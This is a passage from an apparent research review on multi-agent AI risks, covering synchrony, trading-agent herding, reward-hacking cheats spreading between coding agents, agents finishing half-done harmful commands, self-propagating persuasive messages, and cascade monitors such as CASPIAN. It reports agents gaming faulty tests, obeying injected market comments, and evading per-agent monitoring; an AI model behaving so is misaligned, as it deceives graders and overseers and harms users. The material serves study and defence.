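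The proposal's measure of synchrony multiplies each agent's arrow by the agent's importance before averaging. Mitra says that the result runs from 0 to 1, but under the settings for the 10 oscillators, the equations push the importance of synchronised agents to about 2.4, which takes the measure above 1. Mitra also equates full synchrony with completing the task, although agents could be perfectly synchronised and all stuck at the same stage.

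In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 language-model agents on a simulated circle and did not tell them to synchronise. At each of 100 steps, an agent read a description of where the others were relative to it and chose to advance, stay or move back.

Groups running GPT-5.4 mini ended with r of at least 0.9 in all 12 runs with positive coupling when the description was a summary of six numbers, but never when it was a list showing the share of the other agents in each of 24 sections of the circle. Groups running Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite at the stronger of two coupling settings, synchronising in every run with the list and in none with the summary. One version of the list often split the GPT agents into two opposed groups, the pattern that a single order parameter does not detect.

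These results are evidence against using the sine rule to make predictions. Claude agents that read the summary tended to move towards the others but didn't synchronise. The agents had no goals or memory, and the simulation fixed how far each choice moved them, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often agents doing real work synchronise. But it gives operators a reason to measure timing again after they change how software describes a queue or a server's load to agents, even if the underlying numbers are the same.

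### Trading agents

Financial markets are an obvious place to look for synchrony, because many traders selling at once can cause a crash. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in a single asset over 100 rounds. Each run mixed traders using one language model with traders that bought and sold at random. When the agents saw an accurate estimate of the asset's value, prices followed that value more closely as the share of language-model traders rose.

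In another version, every agent also read eight comments each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and value reached five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

This is good evidence that a shared false signal can make agents err in the same direction. However, each condition had only three runs, and the comments told agents to trade on the lower value, so the result partly measures how readily agents follow instructions in what they read. The experiment also could not show whether agents would choose the same moment to trade, because the simulation had them all trade in every round.

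Other evidence on herding is mixed. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language-model traders mostly kept prices near the asset's true value and produced weaker bubbles than people do, though their final results were more alike than people's. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found large differences between models in markets of six agents, and suggests that earlier experiments may have looked stable because they used too few kinds of agent. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Federal Reserve experiments in which agents herded less than people. It found no study that had applied herding measures to live trading by agents.

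*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) separates the effect of similar opinions from the effect of simultaneous trades. Its simulated AI advisers manage 5% of a stock market and follow fixed rules rather than using language models. Some halve a client's holdings after a 15% loss, and others sell when prices become more volatile. When advisers check these rules daily and trade at once, the worst-case market falls are about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as when advisers with the same opinions review clients monthly on staggered dates.

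Spreading clients across ten model providers made no measurable difference to these falls. This is partly due to the simulation's design, in which the advisers' opinions mostly move money between shares and rarely lead them to sell everything. When Kohli gave every provider the same false bad news, the market fell by about 1.2%. The simulation therefore supports checking timing as well as opinions, but it doesn't show that a shared model is harmless.

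### Spreading actions out

Computer networks have long used random delays, growing retry intervals, rate limits and circuit breakers to keep programs from acting at the same time. There is much less evidence on how well these methods work for AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* lists circuit breakers, desynchronisation and limits on agents' action rates among the research topics the foundation wants to fund.

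A random delay is the simplest remedy. If 100 agents are due to start on the hour and each waits a random time of up to ten minutes, about 10 start each minute instead of all 100 in the first. The average delay is five minutes, which is fine for a nightly report but may be too long for an agent that responds to break-ins.

Growing retry intervals reduce the load from repeated failures, usually by doubling the wait each time. Doubling alone doesn't separate agents that failed together, because they all double their waits in step. Pandey and Singh therefore add a random amount. After attempt a, their software waits

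min(30, 2ᵃ + U) seconds,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. This adds little randomness to long waits, and once 2ᵃ passes 30, every agent waits exactly 30 seconds. Choosing the whole wait at random, from zero up to the current maximum, would spread them out much better.

Retry rules do not add capacity. With a limit of 15 requests a minute, 100 conversations need nearly seven minutes to make one request each, however well the requests are spaced. Pandey and Singh say that their rule fixed the problem, but their successful test used a different backup provider because the first one's limit was too low.

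A rate limit caps how often agents can act. Limiting each program in Anthropic's queue to one request every ten seconds would have cut its traffic by a factor of 300. But limits on individual agents don't stop them from acting at the same time, since 100 agents that are each allowed one request a minute can all send it in the same second. A shared limit prevents this, but it makes urgent requests wait behind routine ones unless the queue has priorities.

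A circuit breaker blocks all requests when too many fail. In Agyemang and colleagues' HiveMind system, it does this for ten seconds when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, then allows one request through as a test. This gives the service time to recover, but it also blocks requests that would have succeeded.

HiveMind combines a circuit breaker with shared limits and retries. In tests on a simulated service with at least ten agents, it cut the share of agents that failed from 73–100% to 0–18%, although the work took longer. Retries mattered most, and without them 7 of 11 agents failed. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the agents without HiveMind gave up at their first error. With the full system, two of 11 agents failed in one test and none in another of the same scenario, so small differences between versions mean little.

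In markets, circuit breakers limit trading instead of requests. Kohli compared a circuit breaker with other ways of spreading out trades and measured how each changed the worst falls caused by the simulated advisers.

| Change | Effect on worst falls | Price in speed or missed action |
|---|---|---|
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% | Clients hold unwanted shares for longer |
| Vary the risk rules between clients | −52% | Some clients sell earlier or later than others |
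| Limit the advisers' total trading when it gets too high | −35% | Limit in force on 15% of days |
| All three together | −63% | Limit in force on under 1% of days |

A tighter trading limit cut the worst falls by 59% on its own, but it was in force on 54% of days, so combining the methods worked better. Kohli found no measurable cost to clients overall. Adding random noise to the advisers' opinions made the worst falls up to 12% larger and greatly increased trading, so the randomness has to go into the timing and the rules. Market rules require the controls tested in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), but none of the academic trading systems it rated had them, so developers may not be using even the standard protections.

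Random choices waste capacity too. In Mori and Johnson's four-agent game, agents that choose by coin toss overload the resource in 31% of rounds and leave part of it unused in another 31%. Taking turns would avoid both problems, but it requires coordination. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on such rules. The forum would also open a new channel between every pair of agents that use it.

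## Running experiments on how behaviour spreads between agents

An experiment can show whether agent B copied agent A or both followed the same outside signal, even when the logs would look the same in either case. The experimenter changes what A says. B's behaviour will then change if B copies A, but not if B gets the signal directly.

Random assignment can separate the influence of peers from common causes, even when nobody knows what those causes are. Suppose a coin toss decides which agents see a peer's output. The toss can't depend on an agent's model, prompt or task, so on average these affect both groups equally. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the exposure caused the difference.

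### Designing the experiment

The experimenter needs a behaviour that is easy to detect and either harmless or confined to a sandbox, such as using an odd file name or cheating on a practice coding test. It should be rare in agents that haven't seen it, because if 90% of them would do it anyway, exposure can raise the rate by at most 10 percentage points.

Each agent is then randomly assigned to see either the behaviour or something neutral. The two groups must run separately, or the unexposed agents may learn the behaviour from the exposed ones. Each task should appear equally often in both groups, since the behaviour is more likely on some tasks than others. A neutral message of the same length and format makes a better comparison than no message, because receiving any message can change what an agent does. If exposure has an effect, further runs can change one feature at a time, such as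 the sender's name or whether a grader approved the work.

The same method can test a single event from a log. In the earlier invented extract, reviewer B raised a false alarm about a date check after reading reviewer A's comment. The auditor restores B to the moment before it read the comment and reruns it 20 times with the original comment, 20 times with a neutral comment and 20 times with none. Suppose B raises the alarm in 16 of the runs with the original comment and in 4 of the 20 runs in each of the other two conditions. A's comment raised the probability of the alarm by about 60 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 35 to 85. The auditor needs the reruns with the original comment because B might behave differently each time it reads the same comment.

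This replay tests only A's direct influence on B. If A's comment also changed the coder's next draft and B read that draft, some of A's influence remains after the auditor removes the comment. To measure the total effect, the auditor has to restart the whole group from the moment A wrote the comment.

### Cheating on a faulty test

The largest set of experiments of this kind is about reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six commercial models, and recorded the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

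Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which every correct solution failed. Agents were instructed not to write code to fit particular tests, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it used forbidden means to pass the faulty test. A program flagged suspected cases of cheating, which were then checked by language models that weren't told which group the agent belonged to.

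In Vaid's experiment, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, so peers can't have caused this. The team instructions included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The sentence was a common cause that could have made a whole team cheat without any contact between agents.

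In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect of exposure, because the records came from live teams. Some problems probably lead to more cheating than others, and a team working on one of them would be more likely both to produce a cheat and to copy it.

Another experiment avoided this problem by giving agents prepared records with zero to three accepted cheats. The results for three models were as follows.

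| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One accepted cheat therefore raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate by 52 percentage points, which is still a very large effect but less than the 90 points suggested by the live-team results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

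### Why agents copied the cheat

A teammate's cheat shows an agent a method that works, and the "accepted" label suggests that using it is allowed. Vaid separated these two effects by changing one feature at a time. All the results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Change | Cheated without the change | Cheated with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Add a line saying an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
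| Remove the sentence about how acceptance works | 96% | 81% |
| Remove the "accepted" and "rejected" labels | 96% | 88% |
| Add a note admitting that the test is faulty | 95% | 81% |
| Add an honest agent's "ABORT" note to the record | 96% | 93% |
| Add a chat message from the cheater endorsing the cheat (no labels) | 64% | 63% |
| Add an honest agent's chat warning (no labels) | 64% | 21% |

The same code spread less after an audit reversed its acceptance, so permission matters. But the rate was still 68%, so the method itself probably matters too. Most agents also used the cheat without a peer's example. When the record presented it as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents used it again, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate.

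In one comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, while only 11 of 84 copied one that the experimenter had written. An auditor who plants an artificial example may therefore find much less spread than one written by an agent would produce.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents that saw the cheat in the record cheated. This suggests that rejecting bad work isn't enough if other agents can still read it. It is less clear how much seeing the rejected cheat increased cheating, because Vaid describes no comparison group that had the same reviewer but saw no cheat. In other experiments, the cheating rate without any example ranged from 0% to 44%, depending on the set-up.

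Warnings worked best before the grader had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted. With one unlabelled cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

### Whether the habit lasts

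Vaid also gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose record was empty on the first problem too. The agents did both problems in one conversation, so the first problem was still in their context.

When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the carry-over had disappeared and the models' weights never changed, which suggests that the behaviour depended on what the agent could still read. Operators may therefore be able to remove most of the effect by starting each task in a fresh context, provided the old examples don't return through shared files.

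### Comparing neighbours in a network

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating by one agent could spread widely. Every agent could read unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. Each network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first of two problems rose from 11% of live agents to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached 12%.

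Across the experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This difference is weaker evidence of contagion (a behaviour spreading from agent to agent through exposure) than it looks, because the experiment assigned cheating neighbours at random only in the first round. After that, an agent could cheat, influence its neighbour, and then count as having a cheating neighbour itself. Cheating also became more common in later rounds, so agents with cheating neighbours came disproportionately from rounds in which other conditions had changed too.

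The choice of problem could matter even more. All 3,055 agents working on the second problem, a third of the experiment's agents, followed the rule, even though their networks also contained a planted cheater. If the 2% figure was calculated with these agents included, the difference between the two problems could explain much of the gap between 44% and 2%.

The first round also shows that exposure to the cheater wasn't the only cause. The planted cheater had six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 live agents in each network, yet 11% cheated, so most of those that cheated can't have seen a cheat. Agents can apparently also learn from their teammates' honest failures that honesty doesn't work. Vaid tested this explanation separately and found that 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those with an empty record.

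A cleaner test would place the cheater at a random position and run matching networks with an honest agent in its place. Comparing how the agents next to that position behave in the first round would isolate the direct effect, and comparing whole networks would measure the total spread. The second comparison needs many networks, because agents within one network influence each other, so their results aren't independent.

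Without a control group, it is much harder to tell whether agents copied a behaviour from each other. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the exploit spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. A quarter of the agents responded with audits, boycotts or complaints. The exploit's rapid spread suggests copying, but all the agents faced the same flawed grader, so some could have found the exploit themselves. A second group without the library would have shown how many agents find the exploit without copying.

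### How far the coding results generalise

The faulty-test task is a good model of situations where honest work can't pass, an automated grader accepts cheating, and agents can read each other's solutions. OpenAI's agents were in a similar position before the Hugging Face attack, since most of the tasks they discussed on their message board had never been solved. The task is a much weaker model of ordinary mistakes, or of work that agents can pass honestly. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so they don't show how often one would arise in a real system.

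In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used problems that agents could solve honestly. They trained two small open models to cheat, then gave each model's passing code to agents built on 14 other models, presenting it as examples from a teammate. The examples came from different problems than the ones the agents were solving, so the agents could copy only the method. In control runs, where the source models had skipped one of two training stages, at most about 2% of the agents' submissions were cheats.

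After five examples from one of the trained cheaters, 74% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were cheats, as were 73% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 16% of Claude Opus 5's and 0.2% of GPT-5.5's. This nearly reverses the order of the companies in Vaid's experiments, which used different model versions and different cheats, so a company's name is a poor guide to whether its agents will copy. Results from a single attempt can also be misleading, because GPT-5.5 went on to cheat in up to 25% of the cases where it failed and received the test's error messages.

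Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of six agents, in which only the first agent saw examples from the original cheater. Across all problems, correct solutions gradually replaced the cheats, but on problems that the agents usually failed, cheating often persisted and sometimes grew. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the comments defending one cheat also became more persuasive. When another model, Qwen3-235B, was given five examples from the original cheater, 12% of its submissions were cheats. When the five examples came from the sixth Gemini agent, 67% were. A test of one exchange between two agents would not have shown this increase.

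### From one case to many

In the epidemic model that Wu and colleagues use, an agent first deviates without having seen a bad example. Other agents may then read its output, adopt the behaviour and pass it on. Agents recover if they correct themselves or if someone isolates or resets them.

A deviation that is very rare per decision can still happen often in a large system. If its probability per decision is p, the chance of at least one deviation in M independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ. If p is one in 100,000, the chance of at least one in 100,000 decisions is about 63%.

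Whether it then spreads depends on the reproduction number, which is the average number of new cases that one case causes:

R = number of agents that read each case's output × probability that a reader adopts the behaviour.

If four agents read each output and 30% adopt the behaviour, R is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, and cases grow by 20% in each generation on average. If two agents read it, R is 0.6, and the spread dies out after an average of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 cases, including the first. Halving the adoption rate has the same effect as halving the number of readers. Early recovery also lowers R, because fewer agents read an affected agent's output before that agent recovers.

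A behaviour can die out even when each agent that adopts it passes it on to more than one other agent on average. If an agent has four readers, each with a 30% chance of adopting the behaviour, there is a 0.7⁴ = 24% chance that none of them does. The probability q that a chain eventually dies out satisfies q = (0.7 + 0.3q)⁴, which gives about 60%. Five test runs would all die out about 8% of the time, so a few quiet runs don't show that a system is safe.

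These calculations assume that every reader is new and decides independently. In Vaid's networks, multiplying six readers by the 44% cheating rate gives an R of 2.6, but cheating grew by a factor of about 1.4 per round. The product is too high because it counts an agent with several cheating neighbours once for each of them and includes agents that would have cheated anyway. Auditors should check a calculated R against the growth they observe.

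Hu and colleagues derived a version that includes competition from honest work. Suppose each agent sees k passing submissions from the previous agent, and a small fraction x of them are cheats. The chance that an agent sees one is about kx. If it then cheats with probability θ, about kxθ of its attempts produce cheats. If agents that see no cheat succeed on a fraction u of attempts, the next agent will see cheats in about kxθ / u of the passing work. Dividing by x gives

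R = kθ / u.

With five examples and a 10% adoption rate, R is 0.63 if agents succeed honestly 80% of the time, but 2 if they do so 25% of the time. This explains why cheating faded across the full set of problems but could grow on the hard ones. An auditor who tests only easy tasks may therefore wrongly conclude that a behaviour won't spread.

### Picking up unfinished harmful work

To measure adoption, Wu and colleagues built 20 sandboxed scenarios, such as releasing software, issuing refunds and handling medical messages. A model modified to weaken its refusals started a forbidden task and stopped just before a harmful command ran. The researchers then gave the tested agent this history as if it were its own earlier work, with the instruction "Continue". In one comparison condition the agent received an ordinary task, and in the other it received the harmful request directly. The table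 shows how often agents carried out the harmful action.

| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Unfinished harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An agent's refusal of a direct request therefore does not reliably predict what it will do with work already under way. The differences between the last two columns are unlikely to be due to chance for DeepSeek and GLM-5.3, but they could be for the other two models, since each condition had only one run per scenario. The zeros in the first column are weak evidence of safety, because no failures in 20 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

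The test doesn't measure contagion directly, because no agent passed the behaviour to another. An agent's own apparent history may also influence it more than a message from a peer would, so the 40–95% range shouldn't be used to calculate the reproduction number for a team that exchanges messages.

The unfinished command seems to matter a lot. In 60 runs where the history stopped earlier, DeepSeek never carried out the harmful action, but it never completed the task safely either. Wu and colleagues propose testing all eight combinations of the earlier agent's observations, plan and unfinished command. They also propose substituting a harmless unfinished command of the same form, to check whether agents finish any command they find unfinished, whatever it does.

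### Ideas that agents openly pass on

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that spread can be easy to stop. In *Mind Viruses*, they studied ideas or goals that lead agents to pass them on to others. They had a language model write persuasive messages and repeatedly revise the ones that spread best. Some messages promoted whale welfare or AI supremacy, and others asked agents to install software or delete files.

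The messages spread in a team of six coding agents, and along chains where pairs of agents talked and then lost their memory of the conversation. For a chain, Papadopoulos and colleagues note that an idea tends to reach more and more agents if each agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of passing it on in one meeting. This threshold is the same as R = 1. Agents that had copied a message asking for an action into their permanent instructions passed it on 55% of the time, so each would need to meet only two others. Agents that had saved it in another file passed it on only 17% of the time and would need to meet about six.

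A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions almost completely stopped the messages that asked for actions. The warning still worked when the researchers developed new messages to overcome it, and some warned agents persuaded affected ones to remove the message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted even without a warning. Agents with other work to do often forgot to pass the message on. On a simulated social network, the same search failed to produce a message that spread, partly because unrelated posts diluted it.

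These results make an unstoppable spread of persuasive messages look unlikely for now. The experimental conditions favoured spread in some ways, since many of the agents were idle and could rewrite their own instructions. But the researchers developed the messages mainly against two models, and a longer search might find stronger messages.

The warning worked against persuasive messages but may not work against cheating. Vaid's agents all had a rule against the cheat, but most still copied it once the grader had accepted it, even after a peer warned them. A persuasive message has to include a request to copy it, which makes it easy to recognise, whereas a cheat in a shared record can spread just because it is useful. Adding a general warning about copied cheats to the instructions of Vaid's agents would test this explanation.

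### Influence through unrelated words

*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied influence that nobody could recognise by reading the messages. Some numbers make a model more likely to name a particular animal, although the two have no obvious connection. For example, telling the small model Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers and chose those with the strongest effects.

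The researchers told the first of six agents to promote a number linked to a target animal, and each agent then passed a message to the next. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal and asked every agent for its favourite animal. After conversations about numbers linked to lions, the first agent named a lion 427 times as often as the model did with no conversation, and the last agent named one 3.1 times as often as that same baseline.

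Only part of this increase came from the choice of numbers. When Weckbecker and colleagues repeated the conversations with random numbers, the first agent still named lions about 21 times as often as the model did with no conversation. A neutral message is therefore a better comparison than no message. Compared with the random-number control, the chosen numbers raised the rate about 20-fold for the first agent and 2.1-fold for the last. The last agent's answers differed significantly from the control for only three of the ten animals.

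The effect on truthfulness was small. The researchers chose some numbers that raised a model's accuracy on questions about popular misconceptions and others that lowered it. Accuracy differed between the two sets by an average of 1.0 percentage point for the first agent in a chain of three and 0.4 points for the third. Any of these conversations lowered accuracy much more, from 78.7% to between about 71% and 74%.

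The two kinds of spread need different experiments. Hardly any agent would install the software promoted in the persuasive messages unprompted, so Papadopoulos and colleagues could treat almost every installation as spread. Agents name lions even without seeing the numbers, so Weckbecker and colleagues needed a control to find how many extra cases the numbers caused. The persuasive messages also told agents to copy them word for word, which kept the rate of spread fairly steady along a chain, while the effect of the numbers faded. That effect should weaken further in a team of mixed models, because the link between a number and an animal differs from model to model. However, Weckbecker and colleagues tested only chains in which every agent used the same model.

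## Monitoring a running system and deciding when to raise an alarm

A monitor on a live system has to decide whether to raise an alarm while the run is still going, and it can't rerun the case with and without a suspicious message, as an experimenter can. How often it misses real problems or raises false alarms depends on what it can inspect and where its operators set the threshold. Most of the evidence concerns cascades, in which an error or behaviour grows stronger as it passes through several agents.

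### What a monitor can inspect

The simplest monitors check one message at a time. They can catch a message that is suspicious in itself, such as an order to delete a database, but many harmful messages look ordinary. In the code-review example, "the date check is wrong" is a normal thing for a reviewer to write, and only the earlier messages show that reviewer B took it from reviewer A. Checking one agent at a time has a similar weakness, which the hacking group exploited by splitting its espionage campaign between sub-agents. Anderson believes that all monitoring protocols now in use check agents one at a time, although some research prototypes look at the whole group.

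A monitor that reads the last five or ten turns can detect a claim being repeated. The window length has to suit the speed of the problem, since a short window misses slow cascades but lengthening it delays the response to fast ones. Reading the whole run after it ends avoids choosing a window length, but it is then too late to intervene.

Other monitors use a contact graph, which records who communicated with whom, and look for agents that behave unlike the rest. They can detect patterns that no single message shows. But one agent can contact another without influencing it, and these graphs usually cover only messages, so they miss what agents pass on through shared memory or tools.

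The last option is to estimate influence itself by measuring how much one agent's activity helps to predict another's. This requires detailed logs of every channel. The method is also designed to exclude common causes, so it will probably not raise an alarm when three reviewers overlook the same fault because they run on the same model.

*CASPIAN* compares all these approaches on attacks that spread between agents. The table gives its results for AutoGen, a common framework for building multi-agent systems, with each detector's threshold set so that 5% of normal runs trigger a false alarm.

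| What the detector inspects | Detector | Attacks caught | Caught within five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| How predictable the text is | Perplexity | 13.2% | 7.6% |
| Single messages | PromptArmor, the best of three filters | 36.1% | 25.1% |
| A single turn | Language model | 41.2% | 21.5% |
| The last ten turns | Language model | 61.2% | 44.1% |
| The graph of contacts | BlindGuard, the best of three at this threshold | 64.5% | 52.1% |
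| The whole run, afterwards | Language model | 71.3% | Not possible |
| Estimated influence across channels | *CASPIAN* | 86.8% | 79.2% |

### From influence scores to an alarm

The program starts from a list of which agents can reach which others and ignores every other pair. It covers four channels: messages, shared memory, tools, and runtime behaviour such as delays and errors. On each turn, for each listed pair and channel, it uses the receiving agent's recent history to predict what that agent will do. It then measures how strongly the prediction error is related to the sender's activity. This is a fast approximation of transfer entropy, and it adds less than 1% to the running time.

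The program then combines the four channels into one matrix, with a row for each agent that exerts influence and a column for each agent that receives it. It summarises the matrix by its two largest singular values, which measure the strongest pattern of influence in the group and the next strongest pattern that is independent of the first.

Suppose reviewer A reads the coder's draft, reviewer B reads A's comments, and the coder reads B's. The table shows made-up influence scores for two consecutive turns.

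| Influence from | On the coder | On reviewer A | On reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | – | 0.8, then 0.9 | 0 |
| Reviewer A | 0 | – | 0.2, then 0.8 |
| Reviewer B | 0.1, then 0.6 | 0 | – |

When each row and column has only one non-zero score, as here, the singular values are just the scores. The largest therefore rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the second from 0.2 to 0.8. The program goes on watch if three things happen at once:

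- The sum of the two values grows. Here it goes from 1.0 to 1.7.
- The largest value grows. Here it goes from 0.8 to 0.9.
- The second value gets closer to the largest. Here their ratio goes from 0.25 to 0.89.

The third condition is meant to distinguish a cascade from a busy period. The ratio would have stayed at 0.25 if every score had doubled, and would have fallen if only the coder's influence on A had grown. A high ratio means that influence has more than one strong route, which *CASPIAN* treats as a sign that it will keep circulating.

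That inference isn't safe on its own. Two unrelated pairs of agents with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 would give exactly the same two largest singular values as the second turn of the example, even though nothing could pass from one pair to the other. The program therefore checks for confirmation before it raises an alarm.

It raises an alarm immediately if there is a strong route through the group and either the ratio has shifted suddenly or influence is spread across channels. An even split between two of the four channels is enough to count as spread. A route is strong if its weakest link is at least as high as the average of all the scores, weighted towards the larger ones. In the example, the weakest link on the route from the coder through A to B is 0.8 and the average is 0.79, so the route just qualifies.

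If there is no immediate confirmation, the program waits for 1 / (1 − ratio) turns, rounded up. In the example, the ratio is 0.89, so it waits nine turns. It then raises an alarm if the watch conditions held for at least half of that time and there was at least one sudden shift or spread across channels. The wait is therefore longest when the coupling is tightest, which is odd for an alarm.

Anyone who builds this monitor from the published formulas will run into three problems:

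- The test for a sudden shift compares the ratio's relative change with its absolute change. The ratio starts below 1, so dividing by it always gives a larger number, and every increase counts as sudden.
- The definition of a route includes a single link. The strongest link can never be weaker than an average of all the links, so there is always a strong route.
- Before finding the singular values, the program divides each score by the square root of its row total times its column total, to stop busy agents from dominating. In the example, this turns every score on both turns into 1. For any matrix, it fixes the largest singular value at almost exactly 1, so that value can hardly show growth.

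The software probably differs from the formulas, because removing the route check cut the share of attacks caught across all frameworks from 79.0% to 71.5%. If every case passed the check, removing it would have made no difference. But the alarm rule needs its own test on normal runs before anyone relies on it.

### What the test measured

The test used 727 scenarios from two public collections, 558 with an attack and 169 without. Running each one on four frameworks gave 2,908 recorded runs. The program detected attacks best on AutoGen. On MetaGPT, which gives agents specialised roles, it caught 72% to 78%, depending on the type of attack.

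*CASPIAN* gives inconsistent results for the fourth framework, LLM Debate. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal run, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC for LLM Debate is 0.915 in the paper's comparison of detectors but 0.875 in its comparison of language models. The lower figure is probably right, because it equals the average of the six results for separate types of attack. The comparison of detectors also lists the program as catching 84.2% of attacks on LLM Debate, although it caught no more than 76.1% of any one type. The true detection rate is probably about 74%, which would still beat the other detectors.

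There were only 169 normal runs on each framework, so a 5% false alarm rate means about eight false alarms, and the true rate at the same threshold could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%. Each run's score was the highest the program gave at any point in the run, so the 86.8% doesn't show how early it would have caught the attacks. The 79.2% caught within five turns comes from the alarm rule described above. *CASPIAN* gives no false alarm rate for that rule, which matters because a rule that went off in nearly every run would also catch most attacks early.

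The researchers started every cascade by injecting an attack. Evidence from single agents suggests that monitors can do worse on failures that arise naturally. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) trained monitors on normal runs, using signals such as tool errors and changes in what an agent wrote. The monitors often worked well on injected failures, catching between 48% and 100% of the agents stuck in a loop, depending on the data set. On 11 natural failures, they did no better than chance at telling failed runs from successful ones. The sample was small and came from small models, but the result is a reason to expect less from any monitor tested only on injected failures.

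### Why most alarms can be false

Even if the AutoGen figures held in a live system, most alarms could be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs (1%) contain a cascade. The monitor would catch about 87 of them (86.8%), but it would also raise false alarms on 495 of the 9,900 normal runs (5%). Only 87 of its 582 alarms, about 15%, would be real.

In general, if a share p of runs contain a cascade, the share of alarms that are real is

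0.868p / [0.868p + 0.05(1 − p)].

| Runs with a cascade | Cascades caught per 10,000 runs | False alarms per 10,000 runs | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77%, as in the test | 6,662 | 116 | 98% |
| 10% | 868 | 450 | 66% |
| 1% | 87 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | under 2% |

The monitor is the same in every row, so a team that tests it on a set full of attacks will greatly overestimate how well it works. Nobody knows which row describes a typical deployment. If people spend half an hour on each alarm, the third row means 291 hours of work per 10,000 runs.

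Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few cascades. At a base rate of 1%, only 17% of alarms would be real even if the monitor caught every cascade. For half of the alarms to be real without the monitor catching more cascades, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.9%.

It takes about 300 normal runs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Operators should check whether a quoted rate is per run or per turn. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each turn would raise at least one false alarm in about 39% of 50-turn runs, if the turns are independent.

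### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on what an alarm leads to. If an alarm pauses a run, pausing is worthwhile when

chance the alarm is real × harm prevented > chance it is false × cost of an unnecessary pause.

When 15% of alarms are real, pausing the system is justified only if the harm prevented by pausing for a real alarm is at least 5.7 times the harm caused by an unnecessary pause. When 1.7% are real, the ratio must be about 58. Pausing a nightly report for an hour does very little harm, so even a weak alarm may justify it if the agents can also change customers' accounts. Pausing a system that answers emergency calls would require much stronger evidence. An alarm that only saves extra logs can have a low threshold in almost any system.

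A threshold that works in one system may fail in another. Dubey calibrated a monitor on agents running a Qwen model, then used it on agents running a Llama model with the same tasks and tools. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and separated good runs from bad ones no better than chance. Recalibrating it on the Llama agents raised its AUROC to 0.885. Operators should recalibrate a monitor whenever they change the model or the tools.

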